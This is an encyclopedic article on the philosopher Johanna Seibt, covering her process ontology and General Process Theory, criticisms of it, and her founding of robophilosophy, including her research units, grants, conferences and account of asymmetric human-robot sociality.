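# Johanna Seibt: from process metaphysics to robophilosophy at Aarhus

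## Philosophical training and process ontology

Johanna Seibt, born in 1959, is a professor of philosophy at Aarhus University in Denmark. She works in two fields that rarely overlap. One is ontology, the branch of philosophy that asks what kinds of entities there are; a particular answer to that question is also called an ontology. The other is the philosophy of social robots, which are designed to interact with people according to the norms of human social life. Seibt turned to robots around 2007, after spending nearly two decades on one metaphysical proposal, that the basic constituents of the world are processes rather than things.

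### From Munich to Aarhus

This account of Seibt's training comes largely from her interview with Racciatti (2017) for an Italian philosophy journal, *Conversation with Johanna Seibt*. She studied in Munich with Lorenz Puntel, who knew both the analytic and continental traditions in depth, and she credits him with her lasting interest in systematic philosophy. She began a master's thesis on the problem of universals, the question of whether anything exists that many things can share, such as a colour. While working on it, she came to think that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars was the first, and perhaps the only, person to have worked out a consistently nominalist system, one that does without universals, and the thesis became a study of Sellars.

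Seibt met Nicholas Rescher, Sellars's colleague at Pittsburgh, in Munich. She went to Pittsburgh as a visiting student and applied for the doctoral programme as soon as she arrived, attracted by what she calls its "(non-sexist!) environment". By her account, she was Sellars's last doctoral student. He died in 1989, and she finished under Rescher, with the logician Nuel Belnap as second reader. She also believes her dissertation was an important inspiration for Rescher's 1996 introduction to process metaphysics.

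PhilPeople's *Johanna Seibt*, a directory entry, dates her doctorate to 1990. IxTheo's *Seibt, Johanna 1959-*, a library authority record, lists her as teaching at the University of Texas at Austin from 1990 to 2000 and then at Aarhus, where she headed an international master's programme in philosophy. This suggests that she moved to Denmark in about 2000, though the record gives no year for the move. She was an assistant professor at Austin, according to Racciatti, and at Konstanz she completed her habilitation, the qualification that German universities have traditionally asked of future professors.

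### The argument of the dissertation

In her dissertation, *Towards Process Ontology* (1990), Seibt set out to defend a process ontology rather than to write about Sellars. She decided that she first had to show what was wrong with the alternative, which she calls the substance paradigm or the "myth of substance". She looked for the assumptions that all participants shared in the debates of her day over three standard problems. Then she tried combinations of features that these assumptions ruled out, and kept those that solved the problems and still described something that ordinary speakers could sensibly take themselves to be talking about.

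Each problem concerns a kind of sameness. Given two steel balls that are exactly alike, the problem of individuation is to say what makes them two and not one. The problem of universals is to say what they have in common when both are round. The problem of persistence is to say how a ball that is shiny on Monday and rusty on Friday can be the same ball even though its properties have changed.

Seibt argued that all three are difficult because of about 20 unexamined assumptions. Her *Notes to Process Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the number at over 20, while a 2007 paper has "a dozen or so". The exact number matters little, because a few of the assumptions cause most of the difficulty. Siakel's *The Dynamic Process of Being (a Person)* (2014) picks out two that Seibt regards as especially harmful. One is that all and only concrete individuals are countable,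 fully determinate particulars, where a particular is an entity that can be in only one place at a time. The other is that every entity is either particular or general, and none is both.

Several problems follow from these two. If an individual has to be a particular, then location distinguishes one steel ball from the other, and anyone who finds that unsatisfying has to postulate a hidden individuating factor inside each ball. If everything is either particular or general, the roundness of the two balls must be another kind of entity, wholly present in both places, and philosophers have to explain how it attaches to them. And if an individual is determinate in every respect, the shiny ball and the rusty ball look like two individuals. Philosophers have mostly answered this last puzzle in one of two ways. Endurance theorists hold that the whole ball is present at each moment and is not extended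 in time, while perdurance theorists hold that it is extended in time, with a shiny part on Monday and a rusty part on Friday.

Seibt argues that nobody has to choose, since the puzzles depend on theoretical habits and not on any law of thought. She learned this style of analysis from Sellars, and she likes to quote his remark that "in logic we come always with dirty hands." Logicians usually read ∃x(Fx) as "there is something that is F", and the word "something" already suggests a thing. Sellars and Peter Geach both pointed out that one can quantify over entities that are not thing-like.

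The paradigm in her sense is wider than the old doctrine of substances and their attributes, and Seibt (1997), in *Existence in time*, says that a commitment to them is not essential to it. A philosopher can drop the word "substance", treat the world as made of events or states of affairs, and still keep most of its assumptions.

This argument shows that the three problems depend on certain premises, but not that the premises are false. A defender of substances could keep them and continue working on the problems. The case for abandoning substances therefore depends largely on whether the replacement does better. The dissertation only sketched a replacement, in its last chapter, and Seibt has been developing it since.

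### General Process Theory

The result is General Process Theory, or GPT. Seibt (2007) introduces it in *Forms of Emergent Interaction in General Process Theory* through sentences like "It is snowing", where "it" does not refer to anything that does the snowing. C. D. Broad called such occurrences subjectless activities, and Seibt takes them as her model for what exists, much as substance ontologists take ordinary things as theirs.

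On her analysis, snowing is an occurrence in its own right, not a modification of some person or object. It takes time and can go on in many scattered regions at once. It need not have a definite location, as when somebody says that there is lots of rain in Denmark. Snowing can be measured in amounts, such as an hour's worth, but not counted. It can be unspecific in some respects. We distinguish it from raining by what is going on, not by where. It is also dynamic without being a development. The flakes change place, but snowing has no opening stage that differs from its closing stage, whereas building a house does.

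Seibt calls an entity with this profile a general process. It is an individual, since we can identify it again and say things about it, but it is not a particular. Ontologists are familiar with each feature on the list, but the combination is new and looks contradictory under the substance paradigm.

It is easy enough to accept that snow is a general process, but Seibt makes the more ambitious claim that cups, cats and people are too. To make the claim precise, she defines automerity, or self-partedness: an entity is automerous if, whenever all of it occurs in a region, all of it also occurs in every subregion of that region. The property comes in degrees, according to whether the whole entity occurs in all, some or none of the subregions, and an entity can have one degree in space and another in time. Snowing is maximally self-parted in time, because every minute of a snowy hour contains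 the whole activity. An explosion is minimally self-parted in time, because no stage of it contains the whole explosion. A cup's degree differs between space and time, because no part of the space it fills contains the whole cup but every moment of its existence does. Seibt can therefore treat a thing as the smallest amount of an extremely uneven stuff. She quotes with amusement W. V. Quine's parody of how a process ontologist would report a white cat bristling at a dog: "it's catting whitely, bristlingly, and dogwardly."

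The answer to the persistence problem follows from the case of the cup. If the same activity can occur in two places at once, it can also occur at two times, so what persists is one individual that literally recurs. Seibt applied this to herself in the conversation with Racciatti: she is an activity, "Johanna-ing", which recurs as the same from moment to moment. Siakel works through the case of someone who is pensive, then relieved, then elated. One fairly unspecific individual recurs throughout, and other processes combine with it at each moment to make it more specific. The moods do not contradict each other, because the recurring individual has no determinate mood by itself. This view keeps the endurance theory's strict identity across time but allows, like the perdurance theory, that the individual may be extended in time. Seibt openly states that, on this view, it is a contingent fact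 that Johanna-ing goes on in only one place, and that the same person could in principle occur in two places at once.

Seibt separates ontology from metaphysics and calls it "metaphysically neutral". For her, an ontologist starts with the sentences that speakers of a language accept and the inferences they draw from them, then describes a structure that those sentences could be about. A certain type of process is the counterpart of a coffee cup if its definition yields the inferences that people draw from talk about coffee cups. So "everything is a process" means, in the first place, that a single category is enough to interpret what people talk about in everyday life and in science, which makes the claim weaker than it sounds and easier to test.

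### Parts, levels and interactions

General processes differ in what they do, and Seibt specifies what a process does by saying which processes are part of it and which it is part of. Classical mereology, the standard formal theory of parts and wholes, does not suit this purpose because it treats parthood as transitive, meaning that a part of a part is always a part of the whole. In Seibt's counterexample, pressing your thumb upwards is part of opening a box of wipes, opening the box is part of changing diapers, and changing diapers is part of preserving a baby's health. It would be odd to conclude that pressing your thumb upwards is part of preserving the baby's health.

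Her "levelled mereology" numbers the steps. If x is part of y, x is a 1-part of y. For n greater than 1, x is an n-part of y if x is part of some z that is an (n−1)-part of y. Pressing the thumb is a 3-part of preserving the baby's health without being a part of it in the basic sense. Identity is also relative to level, so two descriptions may pick out the same process at a coarse level and different ones at a finer level. Nothing can be part of itself, but a whole can be part of one of its own parts. This lets Seibt describe feedback, where the working of the whole affects the parts that sustain it. She argues that the classical axioms capture only the countable phrase "is *a* part of", and that "is part of" is the more general relation. This is her answer to a defender of the classical theory who might object that "part" simply changes its meaning between the wipes and the baby's health.

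Seibt also uses the levels to define interaction. Suppose water boils near a window pane. Evaporation is part of the boiling, and having a smooth surface at a certain temperature is part of the pane. Some of these lower-level parts together enter into condensation, a further process that is not part of the boiling or the pane at any level. She calls the structure an interference and the condensation its product. She concedes that almost any two processes satisfy the bare definition, and adds conditions to distinguish causal interactions, mechanisms and self-maintaining systems. This gives GPT a use beyond the old puzzles, because it can explain what has a new property that belongs to a whole group. It is hard to say what the subject of such a property could be if the world is a collection of separate things, but in a world of processes a new process can be the subject.

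She classifies processes in general along five dimensions, which she had already set out in *Free process theory* (Seibt 2004). They are a process's pattern of recurrence in space and time, the number and type of its participants, the way its components fit together (in sequences, forks or cycles, for instance), the shape of its course, and its relation to the environment that generates it. She describes the claim that these five are enough as a research hypothesis.

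Seibt also draws on language to support the scheme. The grammar of Indo-European languages, including their use of articles, favours talk of separate, located items. In *Ontological Scope and Linguistic Diversity*, she argues that, on the standard method of analytic ontology, there are empirical reasons to doubt that any ontological categories hold across all languages. She hopes that GPT, which does not build location into its individuals, will apply to a wider range of languages, including English, Chinese, Samoan and Cayuga, though this remains largely unproven.

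### The difference from Whitehead

Seibt insists that her process philosophy is not a version of Alfred North Whitehead's, the early twentieth-century system that many readers associate with the term. Whitehead's basic unit is the "actual occasion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* describes as an event-like entity that unifies information from the rest of the universe and so becomes new data in turn. Each occasion happens only once, and nothing at the basic level lasts beyond its own moment, so for Whitehead a person is a series of distinct occasions with the right sort of continuity between them. Seibt instead treats a person as one individual that recurs.

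She also thinks that Whitehead did not go far enough. As Siakel reports her criticism, his actual occasions are still countable, determinate particulars, and he needs a second category of general entities, the "eternal objects", to account for the patterns that occasions share. Seibt's General Process Theory uses only one category. On the other hand, Whitehead held that in every becoming something becomes, while Seibt has to defend activities that do not belong to anything.

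### Objections

Siakel, whose exposition is otherwise sympathetic, has doubts about this point. Seibt gives examples of subjectless activities but, Siakel objects, no argument that there are any. In every example the activity seems to need some subject, even if that subject keeps changing or is only a region of space-time.

Seibt could answer this with her 2007 paper, where she allows that other entities may constitute or cause an activity and denies only that the activity needs an entity of a *different sort* to occur in. In her view, the flakes are processes too, and so is space-time, since she treats being located as another case of interference. This is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that flakes are processes. The example was supposed to make that idea plausible, so I think Siakel's worry still applies to the theory's starting point, if not to the finished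 theory.

Zachrau (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Dynamicity*, raises a more damaging problem. The claim that dynamic entities are fundamental is empty until one can say what being dynamic is. Seibt proposes that it consists in strict self-partedness. Zachrau credits this account with explanatory power, since Seibt has applied it to cognition, biology and field theory and can draw fine distinctions with it, but argues that self-partedness is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is not necessary because alpha decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits a small cluster of particles, is surely dynamic but not self-parted. If one temporal part of the decay were already an alpha decay, the rest could not be one as well, or there would be two decays. Self-partedness is not sufficient because pieces of a rock are rock, and the rock on Tuesday is like the rock on Wednesday, but none of this makes it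 seem dynamic.

Seibt can accept the case of the rock, because in GPT a rock is a process anyway, but alpha decay is harder to accommodate. Her 2007 scheme includes developments such as explosions as processes with the minimal degree of self-partedness in time, but that minimum is zero. If having none is enough to count as dynamic, then everything counts and the criterion no longer separates the dynamic from the static, but if it is not enough, alpha decay is excluded. Zachrau defends a rival account, on which being dynamic means being directed forward in time, but the difficulty does not depend on that account. The difficulty does not undermine Seibt's classification of processes, but it casts doubt on the claim that the classification also explains what a process is.

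Oakes (2017), in *The Continuation of Material Being in Seibt's Process Theory*, makes a related point about time, arguing that her account fails to explain why one material thing or event is followed by another at all. Seibt refers readers to this criticism in her notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy but does not answer it there. She also names philosophers in those notes who have moved towards her idea of non-particular processes, including Jennifer Hornsby, who has suggested that human activities are best understood as such processes.

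### Sellars, the encyclopedia and the edited volumes

Seibt kept working on Sellars alongside GPT. *Properties as Processes*, her book on his nominalism, came out in 1990, the year of her doctorate, and a German book on him followed in 2007. The two projects overlap. Late in life, Sellars experimented with "absolute processes", occurrences without a subject, and thought that a person might be a bundle of them. Siakel sees Seibt's view of persons as the kind of theory Sellars had in mind. In a 2016 chapter listed on PhilPeople, Seibt reads Sellars himself as a process monist, someone who holds that only processes exist.

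Her most accessible work is probably the encyclopedia entry on process philosophy. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Johanna Seibt* lists a 2008 version by Rescher and Seibt, and versions from 2012 onwards by Seibt alone. In the entry, she surveys the field, including her own theory, and argues that process philosophy is old and varied and does not belong to any single school, including Whitehead's.

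She also edited three books that are reference points for the field. *Process Theories* (2003) ranges from Aristotle's distinction between change and activity to processes in twentieth-century music. She edited *Theory and Applications of Ontology* (2010) with Roberto Poli, and the *Handbook of Mereology* (2017) with Hans Burkhardt, Guido Imaguire and Stamatios Gerogiorgakis. She wrote the handbook's entries on activity, transitivity, and like-parted and self-parted entities, which are the technical core of GPT. In 2017 she told Racciatti that she wanted "to finally finish" a book-length statement of the theory, but the bibliography at Philosophie.ch, whose latest item dates from 2022, does not list one.

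## The move to social robotics: groups, conferences and books

Seibt came to robots through the concept of interaction. In General Process Theory she had first worked on causal interactions, but in about 2007 she began to look closely at interactions between people, particularly conflicts. The main evidence for this shift is her recollection ten years later, in the conversation with Racciatti.

### Conflict and dialogue

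Seibt was drawn to the topic of conflict by the international crisis that followed a Danish newspaper's printing of cartoons in 2005 that offended many Muslims. She also mentions a more practical motive: philosophers in Denmark have to justify their profession by showing that it is useful to society.

Seibt thinks it is harmful to describe such conflicts, as people often do, as clashes between cultural "identities", because the word suggests fixed traits and so makes the two sides look irreconcilable. On a process view, the self-understanding of a person or a culture keeps changing, and it forms through exchange with whatever that person or culture regards as other. To explain how dialogue can resolve a conflict, she combined Martin Buber's philosophy of dialogue with research on how people find their way in space. Someone trying to get their bearings takes in the surroundings before classifying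 anything in them. Seibt argues that people who really listen similarly withhold judgment for a while and take in a space that contains the other person.

She taught this material at Aarhus in a seminar called *Value Conflicts, Intercultural Dialogue, and Comparative Philosophy* (2011). It also led to a large anthology, Seibt and Garsdal's *How is Global Dialogue Possible?* (2014), with sections on value conflicts and on dialogue between civilisations and between religions. The anthology came out in the same year as her first robotics conference, so her work on the two subjects overlapped. Two of its contributors, the Aarhus ethicist Raffaele Rodogno and the negotiation researcher Daniel Druckman, also worked with her on robots.

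### Nørskov's proposal and a new word

In 2007 Marco Nørskov approached Seibt with a dissertation topic, the philosophy of social robotics. She remembers the first social robot appearing at that time, but this date is a little late, since she also cites Cynthia Breazeal's 2002 book *Designing Sociable Robots*. Nørskov completed the dissertation at Aarhus in 2011.

In their discussions, Seibt and Nørskov came to think that robots of this kind challenge some basic assumptions of Western philosophy, including the assumption that social interaction requires consciousness and intentions on both sides. A person who greets a robot and waits for it to finish speaking seems to be doing something social, although the robot has neither. A literature on the ethics of robots already existed, but the two concluded that ethicists first needed to know what happens when a person and a robot interact, which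 is a question for ontology.

Seibt coined the word "robophilosophy" in 2013. In *Robophilosophy*, her entry for a glossary of posthumanism, she explains that she modelled the word on "robo-ethics", a term from a 2004 appeal by Gianmarco Veruggio, and wanted to signal that social robots raise questions for every branch of philosophy. She defines robophilosophy as "philosophy of, for, and by social robotics", where each preposition stands for a different kind of work.

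Philosophy *of* social robotics is traditional philosophical reflection. Experiments suggest that people accept robots as social partners and even attribute moral standing to them. Seibt takes these reactions, if they are sincere, as evidence against the Cartesian view that self-consciousness, freedom and the ability to act on norms cannot occur separately. Philosophy *for* social robotics offers engineers philosophical tools. Roboticists say that their machines "greet", "recognize" and "collaborate", but they have no shared, precise vocabulary for what the machines do. A philosopher can help supply one, or work out what capacities a robot would need before anyone could say that it "cares" for a patient.

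Philosophy *by* social robotics uses robots to run experiments on philosophical questions. Seibt's example is a pair of self-driving cars, one programmed to judge acts by their consequences, as utilitarians do, and the other to follow strict duties. Researchers would put both through the same situations and see which makes the intuitively better decision in each.

Such a test would show which car agrees with people's intuitions, but a utilitarian could reply that the intuitions are wrong. A Cartesian could likewise say that people who treat robots as social partners are misapplying the concept. For Seibt, philosophy reconstructs the norms for using concepts, and data about how people use them may only show people breaking those norms. She told Racciatti that it is hard to say how far such data should influence philosophy, and she left the question open.

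The word "robo-philosophy", then still hyphenated, reached the public in August 2014 at a conference in Aarhus. The organisers' announcement, Aarhus University's *Conference description*, presented it as a new subdiscipline. This partly gave a name to work already under way. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh had both published books in 2012 on the moral status of machines, and Seibt cites them as outstanding examples of philosophy of social robotics. She and her colleagues added a programme that went beyond ethics, along with the groups and regular meetings to carry it out.

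### From PENSOR to RISR

The first of these groups was PENSOR (Philosophical Enquiries into Social Robotics). Its ten core members and six affiliates came from fields including philosophy, anthropology, psychology, education and computer science. Seibt describes it as the first group in Europe to study the philosophical side of social robotics with such a broad range of disciplines. According to Aarhus University's *Philosophical and Transdisciplinary Enquiries into Social Robotics*, its partners included the Japanese laboratory of the robot designer Hiroshi Ishiguro, who came to Aarhus in 2012, before the field had its name.

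By January 2017 the group was calling itself the Research Unit for Robophilosophy, or R.U.R., also the title of Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot". It later became the Research Unit for Robophilosophy and Integrative Social Robotics (RISR), adding the name of the method for developing robots that Seibt had proposed in 2016. The change seems to have come late, because Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference 2022* still has the shorter name.

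The unit also coordinates TRANSOR, the Research Network for Transdisciplinary Studies in Social Robotics, which runs workshops and talks for researchers at different universities. Its third workshop, in 2016, was about imagination. Later that year, the network combined its conference with the second robophilosophy conference.

### The two large grants

Seibt's largest project, INSOR, aimed to develop Integrative Social Robotics and put it into practice for the first time. Aarhus University records a grant of 15,210,900 Danish kroner, about two million euros, from the Carlsberg Foundation's Semper Ardens programme. The grant paid for a team of 25 researchers from 11 disciplines. A project page, *INSOR What Social Robots Can and Should Do*, lists the values the planned robots were meant to promote, including fairness, authenticity and autonomy. It also lists papers from 2019 and 2020 on mediating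 disputes through remotely operated robots. These papers, with Druckman and Seibt among the authors, combined the research on conflict with the research on robots.

INSOR began in July 2016 and was planned to end in June 2021, but the university records its actual end as 28 February 2025.

A second project, S-FACTTOR (also spelled S-FACTOR), overlapped with it from January 2021. The project examined how a small group works when a robot guides the discussion, and whether the robot can make the group more creative or cooperative. Seibt led it with Iolanda Leite, Kerstin Fischer and Pekka Mäkelä. *Facilitation Robotics for Teams*, from the Nordic research funder NordForsk, gives the funding as 14,987,413 Norwegian kroner, for 15 researchers from seven disciplines in Denmark, Sweden and Finland. NordForsk dates the project to 2021–2024, while Aarhus has it ending on the same day as INSOR.

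### The conferences

Seibt, Nørskov, Rodogno and the Finnish philosopher Raul Hakli founded the Robophilosophy Conference Series in 2013, as part of a project funded by the VELUX Foundation. The conferences have taken place every two years since 2014.

| Date | Place | Theme | Seibt's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Aarhus | Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations | Organiser, with Hakli and Nørskov |
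| October 2016 | Aarhus | What Social Robots Can and Should Do | Series organiser, with Nørskov |
| February 2018 | Vienna | Envisioning Robots in Society: Power, Politics, and Public Space | Series organiser, with Nørskov |
| August 2020 | Aarhus (online) | Culturally Sustainable Social Robotics | Organiser, with Nørskov |
| August 2022 | Helsinki | Social Robots in Social Institutions | Co-organiser; Hakli and Mäkelä led |
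| August 2024 | Aarhus | Social Robots with AI: Prospects, Risks, and Responsible Methods | Organiser |
| August 2026 | Dublin | Connected Futures: Nature, Robots, and Society | Founder of the series; her unit took part |

A local team runs each event, while the series organisers provide continuity and help choose the programme committee. Seibt and Nørskov shared the role of series organiser, Nørskov apparently until 2022.

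The organisers regularly describe the conferences as the largest in the world for humanities research on social robotics. This is plausible, though there are few comparable conferences. Hakli, Mäkelä and Seibt (2022), in their *Preface* to the Helsinki proceedings, counted around 200 participants from 29 countries and about 100 presentations. The 2024 conference had 128 talks and close to 300 participants, and its organisers were surprised that an event of this size was still the largest. Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference Series* also credits the first five conferences with more than 2,000 research publications, including special issues and book chapters, which is harder to accept. The same page gives 80 to 100 contributions as typical for a conference, so five conferences would have 500 at most, and each talk would have had to produce about four publications.

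The attendees' backgrounds have changed more than their number. Philosophers from traditional departments dominated in 2014. Ten years later, more than a third of the contributors had trained in technical or scientific fields, and nearly half of the session talks presented joint work by such researchers and people from the humanities or social sciences. Seibt had wanted this kind of collaboration from the start.

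Artificial intelligence became a theme of its own only in 2024. In *Which AI do we want*, an exchange of letters before the 2024 conference, Marsiske asked Seibt what made the present phase decisive. She replied that social robots had mainly been research tools, and that the industry's promise to build them for every area of life had looked doubtful. She said AI systems that combine text, images and sound now seemed to make socially appropriate behaviour possible. She wanted the conference to discuss, among other questions, whether designers should deliberately limit the AI in robots that people automatically perceive as social agents, so that a human partner always seems more capable.

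### Collaborators

Nørskov introduced Seibt to the subject and organised much of the work that followed. He researches the philosophy of technology and has a special interest in Japanese philosophy and religion. In 2015 he argued that the philosopher Don Ihde's standard classification of relations between people and technology needs substantial changes to cover robots.

Hakli, of the University of Helsinki, works on social ontology, which studies what groups, joint actions and institutions are. During the early discussions, in 2014, he argued that if philosophers loosen the requirements for being social so that robots meet them, they also disturb many of the other inferences people draw from the concept. Seibt responded by treating sociality as a matter of degree, with precise distinctions between its forms.

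The group's empirical work depended heavily on two other colleagues. Malene Damholdt, a psychologist, studies how people perceive a robot's mental capacities and how personality affects their attitudes to it. She was first author of the group's 2015 paper on elderly people and robots, and led the development of a questionnaire on attitudes towards social robots. Christina Vestergaard, an anthropologist, contributed qualitative methods, such as interviews, and a background in conflict resolution. Both co-authored OASIS, the group's framework for describing human-robot interaction. Damholdt now has her own Carlsberg grant of 6.8 million kroner to study people's relationships with robots and chatbots. In Aarhus University's *Tool or companion*, she says the grant will help her continue working with Seibt.

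Oliver Quick came to the unit as a doctoral student working on empathy, sympathy and people's reasons for ascribing moral status. He took part in the mediation experiments, and Aarhus lists him and Seibt as principal investigators of S-FACTTOR.

Ishiguro's laboratory provided robots and people who knew how to use them. Ishiguro is best known for the Geminoid, a robot copy of himself, but the Aarhus group's study with elderly people used his Telenoid, a minimally humanlike robot that a person operates remotely. Aarhus University's *Researchers* lists two other colleagues from Osaka University, the engineer Shuichi Nishio and Ryuji Yamazaki-Skov, who works on remote care for older people. Ishiguro also gave a keynote at the 2014 conference.

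Seibt told Racciatti that cultural differences can make interdisciplinary work harder, but that the work with her Japanese partners had been very productive. She also thought that roboticists build their own culture's assumptions into the way a robot invites people to treat it, so a gesture that expresses recognition in one country may seem impolite in another.

### The robotics books

Seibt has co-edited the proceedings of all six conferences from 2014 to 2024. The volumes have grown longer, and the latest, which she edited with Fazekas and Quick, has 740 pages.

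Seibt and Hakli edited *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), which is mainly for philosophers, though they also suggest it as a textbook for graduate courses on human-robot interaction. The contributors ask in what sense robots can be social and whether they can act on norms. Seibt's chapter is about simulated social interaction.

The other book took much longer. In January 2017 Seibt said she was finishing *Robophilosophy* for MIT Press, and her glossary entry had already listed it as forthcoming that year. In October 2024 she expected it in 2025. Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov's *Robophilosophy* (2026) came out in January 2026, with 480 pages. After an introduction by Seibt and Hakli, it has one part for each preposition in the definition. The part on philosophy *of* social robotics includes chapters by Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, and one by Rodogno on robots that nudge people towards certain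 choices. The part on philosophy *for* social robotics contains the OASIS framework and a chapter by John Sullins on whether practical ethical judgment can be automated. In the last part, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers asks how to give robots ethical common sense, and Domenico Parisi and Stefano Nolfi propose robotics as a new science of human beings.

The delay matters because the editors planned the book before the advances in AI that changed the subject of their 2024 conference. The book's general questions about sociality and moral status are still relevant, but the 2024 proceedings contain more research on robots with generative AI.

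### Professorships and present role

In 2017 Seibt was a professor with special responsibilities at Aarhus, a type of post that Danish universities create for a particular research area. Hers was "Transdisciplinary Process Studies for Integrative Social Robotics", which combined the two sides of her work. She became a full professor in 2019 and gave her inaugural lecture on 9 June 2022.

In her lecture *Ending the Humanities* (2022), Seibt argued that the usual defence of the humanities, that they are useful, undermines itself. If people come to think of knowledge as the ability to generate useful patterns, then machines can produce it, and usefulness is no longer a reason to keep the humanities. She proposed building the intrinsic values of the humanities into the development of technology, which would require universities to reorganise both teaching and research. However, she also appealed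 to usefulness when she recommended her own method, saying that it would create jobs for humanities graduates and protect companies from failed products. She can consistently offer these benefits as welcome side effects, but universities and companies would probably find them the most persuasive arguments.

Seibt still directs RISR in late 2026, but the unit looks smaller than in the years of the large grants. Aarhus University's *Our Team*, revised in August 2026, lists a core team of six. Damholdt, now a professor, is based in the psychology department, and Nørskov is now a special consultant in data governance at the university. Vestergaard and Peter Fazekas are external members. The remaining member is Ghulam E Mustafa Abro, a postdoctoral researcher who works on drones. The newest project on the unit's list, DARE, is about the design of assistive robots. It involves six researchers and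 runs from 2025 to 2027.

Much of Seibt's recent activity is teaching and public discussion. Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy and Integrative Social Robotics* reports that she and Abro gave invited talks at Maynooth University in Ireland, and that she discussed robots in everyday life with people from industry and public services. She has also been invited to teach at a winter school on AI and robotics at Örebro University in Sweden. The unit has introduced an online tutorial, Project CURSOR, on how social robots can respect local traditions and expectations.

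## How she describes and judges human-robot interaction

In 2010 the Danish Council on Ethics declared interaction with care robots "too undignified for a human to enter into". In her chapter of Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, Seibt suggests that it may be presumptuous to judge this without first investigating in detail what happens between a person and a robot. She also points to studies in which people with autism or dementia benefited more from a robot than from human contact.

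### Of, for and by

Robophilosophy is philosophy "of, for, and by social robotics", and each of the three covers more than describing human-robot interaction. Philosophy *of* social robotics, for example, includes a question about the basis of political authority. Western democracies base this authority on a conception of the person in which reason, freedom and the ability to act on norms belong together. Robots that act on norms and have great economic power, but are not free, would separate these capacities. Philosophers would then have to ask what political authority rests on.

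Philosophy *for* social robotics also has to work out who is morally and legally responsible when a person and a robot act together. Philosophy *by* social robotics could help with an old dispute over whether people understand each other's minds by applying a theory, by simulating the other person, or by perceiving directly what the other is up to. Researchers could vary the design and abilities of a humanoid robot and see which account fits people's reactions best.

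Seibt regards these as three dimensions of one research space, so a single project can be placed on all three. Her descriptive work offers roboticists a vocabulary and requires philosophers to change their idea of what a social interaction is.

### Why the "as if" is not fiction

Words like "greet" and "recognise" assume too much when applied to robots. In the Goethe-Institut's 2020 interview *Learning How to Live With Robots*, Seibt said that robots do not recognise, answer or choose anything, because these capacities would require consciousness. Anyone who says that a robot literally recognises people has to reduce recognising to a pattern of behaviour. When we say that a dog recognises its owner, we understand this as a metaphor. We have no such settled understanding for robots, and she calls the usual descriptions of them "both wrong and yet not entirely wrong".

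In a lecture recorded on Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?*, given before the 2024 Robophilosophy conference, she distinguished several responses. Reductionists say that humans are mechanisms too, so the same words fit both humans and robots. Constructivists say that nobody owns a concept and we can extend it. Fictionalists keep the human words but treat the interaction as a kind of theatre. Seibt prefers to develop a more finely divided vocabulary, an approach she calls diversification.

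Her longest argument is against fictionalism. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the robot Kismet, wrote that people would deal with such a machine "as if it were a person" and eventually treat it like a friend. On a fictionalist reading, this is only make-believe, so no social interaction takes place and philosophers have nothing to revise. Seibt replies that make-believe depends on resemblance. A child can treat a stick as a horse because the two are alike in some way. But when we call something a person or treat it as one, we take on commitments towards it, as we do when we make a promise, rather than give a description that it could fit more or less closely. We either undertake a commitment or we do not, and someone who pretends to undertake one has failed to do so. So treating a robot "as if" it were a person is already a real social act.

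The theatre looks like a counterexample, since the actor who plays Romeo promises Juliet to return and is not bound by it. Seibt answers that the promise belongs to Romeo, while the actor is committed only to playing him. This answers the theatre case, but a fictionalist could say that someone who wishes a robot good morning is also playing a character. On a related, more recent theory, the depiction model, people understand a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they understand a puppet. In 2023 Seibt replied that depiction may be one phase in a longer process of making sense of a robot, and that robots can actually carry out some basic social actions. This reply is more moderate than her original argument that fictionalist interpretations are incoherent.

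### Simulation and asymmetric sociality

Seibt instead moves the "as if" from the human to the robot. The person really greets the robot, which simulates a greeting. This matters for ethics because some critics object that social robots draw people into inauthentic, make-believe relationships. If the person's side of the exchange is genuine, that objection doesn't hold.

It also means giving up the requirement that both sides have consciousness and intentions, a requirement she and Nørskov had already questioned. Seibt calls sociality asymmetric when one partner has the relevant capacities and the other lacks or only simulates some of them. Mark Bickhard, who also works with a process metaphysics, takes a stricter view in the same volume. He argues that a social agent needs a stake in the world, meaning interests that make it establish and repair relationships. Such stakes, he argues, depend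 on the way living systems maintain themselves. He concludes that present robots, which have no such stake, are not genuine social agents, though future ones might be.

Seibt can accept what Bickhard says about the robot. They disagree about whether an *interaction* can be social when one side only simulates, which is partly a question of how to use the word "social". She treats sociality as a matter of degree, so she doesn't have to answer yes or no.

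Her account of simulation draws on General Process Theory, since she defines simulation as a similarity between processes. She distinguishes five modes, from the closest to the loosest: functional replication, imitation, mimicking, displaying and approximating. They differ in how much of the original process's structure they reproduce. With full realisation as a sixth option, each step of an interaction can occur in six ways, so a robot with three steps to perform has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. Seibt calls the full set of combinations for both partners the "simulatory expansion" of the interaction.

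OASIS, the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions, grew out of this. It combines the five degrees of simulation with about ten levels of sociality, which Seibt collected from the disciplines that study social behaviour. At the lowest levels, living things coordinate through evolved or conditioned responses, as when people in a lift keep rearranging themselves to stay as far apart as possible. Further up, people conform to etiquette, see directly what someone else is doing, or infer it. At the top, they act as a team and feel that a new joint subject is involved. Seibt says there could just as well be nine or eleven levels, since the idea of levels matters more than their number.

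### A greeting, step by step

In the Bielefeld lecture, Seibt used the example of a greeting in which one person recognises another, smiles and says hello. She put the robot Kismet in the place of the person who starts the greeting. She rated its recognition as "displaying", because its recognition module is poor, and its smile as worse still. She rated its hello as "mimicking", because its voice is good. Sophia, a later humanoid robot, got a different set of ratings for the same three steps. The ratings were only illustrations, but they show how two robots that both "greet" can differ in what they do.

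The next step is to identify the level of sociality involved. A robot that keeps a suitable distance and waits its turn may really coordinate with people at a low level. Its hello conforms to a norm of politeness, but the robot does not *follow* the norm, which would require understanding it. Robots have generally simulated the lower levels better than the higher ones. Seibt added in the lecture that this pattern no longer quite holds, and language models are the likely reason.

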